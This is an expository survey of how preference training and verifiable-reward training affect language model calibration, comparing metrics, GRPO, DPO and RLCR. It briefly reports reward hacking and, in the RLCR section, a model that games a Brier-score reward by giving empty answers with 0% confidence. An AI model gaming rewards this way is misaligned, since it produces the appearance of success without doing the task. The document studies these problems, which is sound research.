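# Whether fixes for overconfidence carry over between preference training and verifiable-reward training of language models

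## Calibration and the two kinds of reward

Calibration is how closely a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. A model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident, which is a problem for anyone who cannot check its answers independently. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. One is less confident when it is wrong, so its users know which answers to check, while the other is equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

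During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it responds, partly by rewarding some responses over others. These rewards come from two kinds of label. In preference training, the label records which of two responses is better. In verifiable-reward training, a program checks the answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Either kind of training can make a model overconfident, and researchers have proposed fixes for both, usually designing each fix for only one kind of label.

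### Measuring confidence

Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The confidence figure can come from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, though researchers often adjust for length because longer answers otherwise tend to get lower probabilities. Alternatively, the model can write its confidence in the text, as in "I am 80% sure", which is called verbalized confidence. A model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on the other, and most users see only the text.

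Three measures recur in this literature. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table shows how the measures differ on three sets of confidence figures the model might have given for those same ten answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% on five answers (all right), 80% on the other five (two right) | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
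| 100% on the same five answers, 40% on the other five | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. In the first row, the only bin has confidence and accuracy of 0.7, so the ECE is 0. In the second row, the 100% bin has no gap. The 80% bin has an accuracy of 40%, a gap of 0.4, and holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

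AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. In the first row, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value expected by chance. In the second row, the correct answer has higher confidence in the 15 pairs that include one of the five correct answers at 100%, and the two correct answers at 80% tie in the other six. The AUROC is therefore (15 + 3) / 21, or 0.86.

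The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the first row it is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

The first row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence figures can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50%, which has an ECE of zero. The second row is overconfident, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70%, but its figures still carry information about which answers are right. Replacing every 80% with 40% produces the third row, which has the same AUROC and no calibration error. Relabelling can't make the first row's figures informative in this way, because every answer there has the same figure.

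The Brier score responds to both faults. Unlike ECE, it is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the model states the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p, so stating a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse.

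Papers measure calibration differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Their "AUC" measures how accurate a model is on the answers that remain when it skips the least confident ones, which is different from AUROC.

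### Training on preferences

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and human labellers pick the better response in each pair. These pairs are used to train a reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single number R instead of a next token.

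The link between the number and the labellers' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B at σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the reward model means minimizing

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

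This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 points to both changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal model if their difference depends only on the prompt. A reward of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, since it may belong to a correct answer or to a wrong answer that beat an even worse one.

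In the third step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty keeps the responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

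Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. For any reward R, the model π that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(R/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving for R gives

R = β log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

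where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to the response. In the Bradley-Terry loss the last term cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model. DPO thus has an implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), which is positive for responses that training has made likelier and negative for those it has made rarer.

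These formulas have no term for confidence, so it affects the reward only through the text of the responses. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tend to favour responses that state high confidence.

The first reports of calibration loss predate that finding and mostly concern token probabilities. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, examined models after RLHF as a side experiment and found them apparently very miscalibrated. Flattening the models' probabilities with a single temperature adjustment largely fixed the problem on three different tests. This resembles the move from the second row of the table to the third, since the probabilities still carried the information but were on the wrong scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a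 multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse.

Tian and colleagues saw the same decline in the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities, but found that verbalized confidence was often better calibrated. On TriviaQA, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had an ECE of 0.140 when they estimated its answer probabilities by repeated sampling, and 0.068 when it wrote out its confidence. On science exam questions, asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered ECE from 0.256 to 0.065. But Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, had a higher ECE on the same science questions when it wrote out its confidence for a single guess (0.265 against 0.216).

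Preference training itself may cause less of the damage than these reports suggest. The GPT-4 comparison measures the combined effect of all training after pretraining. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) separates the stages and attributes most of the harm to supervised instruction tuning, with no significant further loss from RLHF. There is little public evidence either way for the largest recent models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

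### Training on checkable answers

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training project, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a reasoning model with rewards of this sort for mathematics, code and logic, and with a reward for correct formatting. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because such models are open to reward hacking, in which the language model finds ways to score well without answering well.

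The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in DeepSeekMath) and uses the group's average as the expectation. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

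Training makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

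Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In a group of 64 answers, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 7.9, while each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 when half the group is correct.

The choice of algorithm is separate from the choice of label. DeepSeekMath originally ran GRPO with a learned reward model trained on judgments of correctness, and Tulu 3 ran PPO with a checker. DPO works with pairs ranked by a rule instead of a person. One pipeline can also use both labels. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined preference rewards for helpfulness and safety with rule-based rewards for reasoning. Moving a fix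 from one kind of training to the other therefore means changing the label, though the algorithm may well stay the same.

A 0/1 reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer the model was sure of, and models trained this way can be overconfident too. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a plain 0/1 reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63.0% of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures that a model with that accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence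 in every answer.

Results for token probabilities are more mixed. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained one Qwen2.5-7B model in several ways on the same mathematics problems. After GRPO with a 0/1 reward, the model's confidence before it began to reason predicted which problems it would solve worse than chance (an average AUROC of 0.32, against 0.59 before this training). But its confidence in finished solutions had become useful. When only the most confident tenth of the solutions voted on the final answer, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. Both results concern how well confidence ranks problems or solutions, which can improve even while the model remains overconfident.

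### When the label changes

Proposals for preventing overconfidence during training fall into four families. In the first, the model states its confidence as a number next to its answer, and the reward includes a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, as in the RLCR method of Damani and colleagues. The second, abstention credit, gives "I don't know" a reward between those for a wrong and a correct answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under 0/1 grading, declining to answer gets no reward, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. The third corrects the reward model or the preference data. Leng and colleagues, for instance, retrain the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. The fourth trains confidence separately from the answer. In the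 version by Ma and colleagues, the reward for correctness acts only on the reasoning, and the reward for calibration acts only on the tokens that state the confidence.

Each of these fixes assumes a particular kind of label. The Brier score compares the stated confidence with a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for an incorrect one. A preference pair doesn't provide that label, since the better of two responses can be wrong and the worse one right. Likewise, a fix to the reward model can't be applied when a program assigns the reward, because there is no reward model to change. What happens, then, to a fix built for "correct or incorrect" when the only label is "better or worse", and vice versa?

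No published study seems to have tested the same fix, unchanged, in both preference training and verifiable-reward training. Some claims about transfer come from tests of an adapted fix, and others are derived mathematically from the reward functions. The rest are inferred from how a fix is supposed to work and are the least reliable.

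## Whether both kinds of training lose calibration for the same reason

One explanation for the overconfidence that follows both kinds of training is that maximizing any reward concentrates a model's probabilities on the responses that score best. Another is that the causes differ. In preference training, reward models give higher scores to confident wording, whereas in verifiable-reward training, the checking program gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states and does not penalize wrong guesses. The disagreement matters because a fix can carry over only if the fault it corrects exists in both kinds of training. The evidence so far suggests that token probabilities become overconfident for the same reason in both, but that models overstate their confidence in words for different reasons.

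### Sharper probabilities under any reward

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compare training objectives to argue that both kinds of training lose calibration for the same reason. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π over the training answers, where π is the probability the model gives to each answer. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For example, if answer A is right 60% of the time on a certain type of question and answer B 40%, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, which is the calibrated value.

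Maximizing expected reward pushes the model to put all its probability on the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%. If the model answers A with probability π, its expected 0/1 reward is 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π, which is highest at π = 1. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model, weighted by β, does little to prevent this. With the penalty, the optimal odds of A over B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.2/β). If the starting odds are 1.5 and β = 0.05, the new odds are about 82 to 1, so the model gives a probability of 99% to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

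DPO has a similar effect. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time and the starting model finds them equally likely. The DPO loss is lowest when β times the change in log-odds equals log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.05, that makes the odds of A over B about 3,300 to 1. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls it "preference collapse" when a model favours one response more strongly than the labellers did. The paper finds that the collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one option whether or not it is right.

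If every pair in the data has only one label, the DPO loss has no minimum. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Alignment Paradox* that the gradient never reaches zero, so further training keeps widening the gap between the two responses. They also followed the open model Tulu 3 through its post-training, which included both DPO and 0/1 rewards. After each stage, they asked it the same 22,267 factual questions and selected the answers with at least 95% confidence, measured from length-adjusted token probabilities.

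| Latest training stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| 0/1 rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

In a calibrated model, at most 5% of these answers would be wrong. The pretrained model met that standard, but each later stage moved further from it, and confident errors rose from 63 to 852. Because the stages ran one after another, the last row can't isolate the effect of 0/1 rewards. It shows what they add to a model that DPO has already sharpened. Supervised fine-tuning also increased the share of errors, which the argument from cross-entropy doesn't predict.

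Huang and colleagues then capped the widening gap during DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to test whether the gap causes the errors. After eight passes over the data, ordinary DPO produced 2,409 confident errors and the capped version 1,559. After one pass, the figures were 1,630 and 1,591. The gap therefore accounts for much of the harm from prolonged training but little of the harm from a single pass.

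### Rewards for stated confidence

The arguments about sharpening concern the probabilities of answers, but verbalized confidence is part of the response, so a reward model can score it directly. Leng and colleagues tested how reward models do this, using RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score and appended random scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They tested a reward model of the kind used in PPO (ArmoRM-Llama3-8B) and a DPO model (Tulu-2-DPO-7B), whose implicit reward can also rank responses.

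| Responses compared | Result for both models |
|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected, without confidence scores | The chosen response usually won |
| Chosen with low confidence, rejected with high confidence | The rejected response won much more often than before |
| The same chosen response with high and with low confidence | High confidence consistently won |
| The same rejected response with high and with low confidence | High confidence consistently won |

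The last two comparisons are the most informative because the responses differ only in the confidence number. A preference for high confidence on a good response may be harmless, but these models had the same preference on bad responses.

To test how this bias affects training, Leng and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B twice with PPO, using the same biased reward model. In the first run, no prompt asked for a confidence score. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model could reward high stated confidence. They tested both models on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The model from the second run had the higher ECE in nine of the twelve tests. On CommonsenseQA with reasoning, for example, its ECE was 0.265 against 0.177, and its AUROC was 0.56 against 0.63. With Mistral-7B the differences went in both directions, so the size of the effect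 depends on the model or on its reward model. Their two remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C, both change how stated confidence affects the reward.

A checking program can't have this bias. Suppose a model writes its answer first and its confidence afterwards. The answer has already settled the reward, so "60%" and "99%" get the same reward. On average, over the figures the model might write, the training update makes none of them more likely. A biased reward model gives "99%" a higher reward, so training makes it more likely.

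So a 0/1 reward doesn't correct overconfidence, but it doesn't directly reward it either. Lee and Lee (2026) similarly write in *RL-ARC* that calibration can deteriorate severely because training on verifiable rewards doesn't explicitly account for it. A 0/1 reward does encourage guessing, because declining to answer gets no reward.

A reward that doesn't depend on confidence doesn't explain why confidence rises, as it did during GRPO in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. The rise may be a side effect of training that makes the model more certain of its answers, since the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence figure. This is an inference, and none of these experiments isolates the effect.

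Some evidence suggests that stated confidence has its own source inside the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably. A model's written confidence could therefore be wrong even when its token probabilities are informative.

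Training on checkable answers also doesn't have to ruin stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being correct of 0.94 for five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and 0.48 for the other models. But the two groups differ in many ways besides their rewards, and a model that overstates every probability by the same amount can still have a high correlation.

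### One model trained three ways

Xie and colleagues tested the shared-cause account by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning. They trained each copy for 1,600 steps on the same data and evaluated it on seven tasks covering reading comprehension, news classification, common sense, mathematics and trivia. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data also included yes-or-no questions of this kind. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

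| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

The paper's abstract reports that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, yet ECE fell after both. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate. If its accuracy goes from 78% to 81%, its ECE falls from 0.22 to 0.19, although its confidence hasn't changed.

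The averages over six of the seven tasks fit this explanation. GRPO raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 0.022, while DPO raised accuracy by 3.8 points and lowered ECE by 0.040. Training with a reward model shows the same pattern. When Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with ordinary PPO, its ECE on school mathematics problems fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.52, so its stated confidence was still almost useless for finding its errors. A lower ECE is evidence of better calibration only if accuracy has stayed about the same or the confidence figures themselves have improved.

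Rising accuracy can't explain every fall in ECE that Xie and colleagues measured, though. On TriviaQA with supporting documents, DPO lowered ECE from 0.158 to 0.123 while accuracy fell from 72.7% to 72.0%. The clearest exception is TriviaQA without the documents, where accuracy hardly moved (54.2% before, 54.4% after GRPO and 53.3% after DPO) but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 after GRPO and 0.172 after DPO. The researchers sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. For each model, the table shows the two neighbouring groups on either side of 50% accuracy.

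| Model | Group below 50% accuracy | Group above 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 45% right, confidence 1.00 | 59% right, confidence 1.00 |
| After GRPO | 44% right, confidence 0.01 | 67% right, confidence 0.96 |
| After DPO | 42% right, confidence 0.29 | 62% right, confidence 1.00 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 44% right, confidence 0.46 | 64% right, confidence 0.64 |

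After either GRPO or DPO, confidence jumps from near 0 to near 1 where accuracy passes 50%. This is what reward maximization should produce. If the reward is 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No", the best policy is to say "Yes" with certainty whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on the same judgments minimizes cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, so its best output is the true probability. GRPO and DPO produced nearly the same jump, which is the best evidence that they share a cause.

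But the experiment changed the training algorithm while still basing the labels on correctness. In each DPO pair, the preferred response was a correct answer, and the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong answer label or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty string. No person or reward model judged which response was better. The results therefore show that DPO sharpens probabilities even when its labels are based on correctness, but they can't show what real preference labels add.

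According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3's original training had already ended with GRPO, so their supervised run tested whether fine-tuning can restore a model's calibration after reinforcement learning. They did not test this on a model that had only been through DPO. Xiao and colleagues had already run a similar test on four models whose developers had used DPO or RLHF, fine-tuning them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For a Tulu version of Llama 3.1 trained with DPO, ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.024 while accuracy rose slightly, from 62% to 64%. For the other three models, ECE fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.04–0.07. It also fell for all four on a science test that was not in the fine-tuning data.

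Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers has repaired the calibration of token probabilities after both kinds of training, though in separate studies with different models and questions. It requires known answers, which an ordinary preference dataset doesn't contain. It also doesn't always work so well. When Xiao and colleagues trained the Tulu model on the text of the questions as well as the answers, its accuracy rose to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. This result and the rise in confident errors after Tulu 3's supervised stage suggest that the repair depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the use of cross-entropy.

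### A cause specific to GRPO

Another possible cause is that GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied questions whose outcomes are partly random, such as whether suppressing a gene will have a strong effect on a cell. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so an honest probability should earn the highest expected reward.

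Under GRPO, the stated probabilities nevertheless became extreme. On simulated data, the ECE was 0.239 with GRPO and 0.002 when the division was removed. It was 0.005 with PPO and 0.002 with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide. In the gene experiments, which used the language model Qwen3-4B, the ECE was 0.292 with GRPO and at most 0.040 with the alternatives. Accuracy was about the same for all the methods.

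An example shows how the division does this. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a group contains three predictions: 60%, 70% and 80%. GRPO scores all three against the same outcome. The standard deviation of their rewards is 0.12 if the event happens and 0.28 if it doesn't. The table gives each prediction's expected advantage.

| Prediction | Without the division | With the division |
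|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 80% | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the overconfident prediction the highest advantage, which the true probability would otherwise have. The 80% prediction gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. The standard deviation is larger when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the loss more than the gain. This distortion grows as the predictions move towards the extremes, which makes the error self-reinforcing. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in the advantages when they replaced the logarithmic reward with the Brier score.

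This result also limits the shared-cause account. PPO and RLOO also maximize reward, but the models trained with them stated well-calibrated probabilities. Maximizing reward can concentrate a model's token probabilities on one figure, but if the reward is a proper scoring rule, that figure can still be the right probability to state.

In preference training, the same bias can't occur with DPO or standard PPO, because neither divides by a group's standard deviation. GRPO with a reward model does, but an ordinary reward model always gives the same response the same score. All the responses in a group then share one divisor, which changes the size of the update but not which response it favours. The same is true of a mathematics problem with a fixed answer and a 0/1 reward. The bias therefore needs a random outcome as well as the division.

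Preference labels can be random in this way, since people disagree about which response is better. The derivation implies that a judge model would become overconfident if developers used GRPO to train it to predict the chance that a person will prefer response A, and scored each group of predictions against one person's vote. Bereket and Leskovec name preference modelling as a task with random outcomes, but they didn't run this experiment. Leaving out the division should also work here, because their derivation depends on the algorithm and not on where the label comes from.

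### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Both accounts treat calibration as something a model keeps or loses as a whole. A comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that it also depends on when one measures the model's confidence. They trained copies of one Qwen2.5-7B model with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO on 0/1 rewards, or on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and a larger model supplies target probabilities for each token. After GRPO, the model's confidence before reasoning ranked problems worse than chance, but its confidence in finished solutions was useful.

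These results don't contradict each other. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while confidence after reasoning estimates how likely a particular answer is to be correct. A model can be good at one of these estimates and bad at the other.

Li and colleagues also used confidence during reasoning, abandoning solutions when confidence dropped and choosing the answer by a vote among the rest. For the supervised model, cutting the text to 30% of its full length raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 18.8% to 26.9%. For the GRPO model, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.1% at half the length but fell back to 22.9% at 30%. This is because, after GRPO, correct and incorrect solutions start with almost the same confidence and differ only once the model has committed to an approach, so stopping early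 discards correct solutions along with incorrect ones. Ignoring confidence in the opening part raised accuracy at 40% of the length from 22.1% to 26.1%. In the distilled model, incorrect solutions eventually had higher confidence than correct ones.

Xie and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced the most informative confidence, but Li and colleagues found a different ranking of training methods. In Li and colleagues' experiment, voting with only the most confident tenth of finished solutions lowered the supervised model's average accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%, although the same filter helped the GRPO model. One likely reason for the difference is that Xie and colleagues trained their supervised model to judge its own answers, while Li and colleagues trained theirs only to imitate correct solutions and measured confidence from the model's probabilities as it generated solutions.

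Li and colleagues used only mathematics problems and added no preference training to their instruction-tuned starting model. It is still unknown whether preference training also leaves confidence unreliable at the start of reasoning and useful at the end.

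## The case for scoring stated confidence

A 0/1 reward does not depend on stated confidence, so advocates of scoring rules propose scoring the confidence along with the answer. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning with a suitable proper scoring rule should produce calibrated confidence. The method needs only the existing correctness labels, with no second model or new data.

The main example is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani and colleagues. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which other rewards have the same properties and tests what happens when a reward lacks them.

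### The RLCR reward

Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual 0/1 reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer therefore gets 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer gets −q². The table shows the rewards for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

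| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The honest figure has the highest average, and this holds for any probability. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

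The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence p, which gives p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score doesn't have this second property on its own. With honest confidence, its expected value as a reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with a 0/1 reward and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its ECE and accuracy were both 0.

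The probability p needs interpretation because the answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues treat p as the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing power. In practice, p is the share of right answers among cases that look alike to the model. Training counts an answer as right when the checker accepts it, so systematic errors in the checker would bias the confidence the model learns.

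### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it required information from two paragraphs. The eight included both of these for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

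They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science. For comparison, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the model trained with a 0/1 reward had answered correctly.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
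|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0/1 reward, confidence from the classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR and the 0/1 reward led to nearly the same accuracy, so better answers don't explain RLCR's lower ECE. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.24. The model trained with the 0/1 reward scored 0.37, and the RLCR model scored 0.21. A model could therefore get most of this improvement by lowering its confidence to the right average level. The smaller remaining part comes from telling right answers from wrong ones.

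The results on the other datasets matter more to anyone using such a model outside its training task. On those datasets, training with a 0/1 reward raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a large error. They also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 1. The RLCR model's total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, though less so than for the model trained with a 0/1 reward.

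Averages over datasets can also hide cases where a model appears well calibrated by coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time. The model trained with a 0/1 reward appeared well calibrated there only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly every question in every dataset.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On three mathematics tests, average ECE was 0.26 with the 0/1 reward and 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy was 72.9% and 72.7%, respectively. The separate classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, and it was better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. However, the RLCR model's written analyses of mathematics problems were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps of the solution.

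To improve the analyses, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC after RLCR to 0.78, but accuracy outside mathematics fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

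RLCR changes the prompt as well as the reward, since it asks the model to analyse its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the two effects on HotpotQA:

| Training reward | Analysis requested at test time | ECE | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | No | 0.37 | 92 |
| 0/1 | Yes | 0.34 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 249 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking for an analysis adds slightly to it but more than doubles the length of the response.

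The method also works on other models, though not equally well. After training on HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with a 0/1 reward, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 and 0.36. Lee and Lee used RLCR as a baseline for a rival method. On mathematics, all three models they trained had a lower ECE with RLCR than with a 0/1 reward, but their accuracy was also 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 0.22 with RLCR and 0.40 with a 0/1 reward. Lee and Lee's tests included harder competition problems, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Damani and colleagues.

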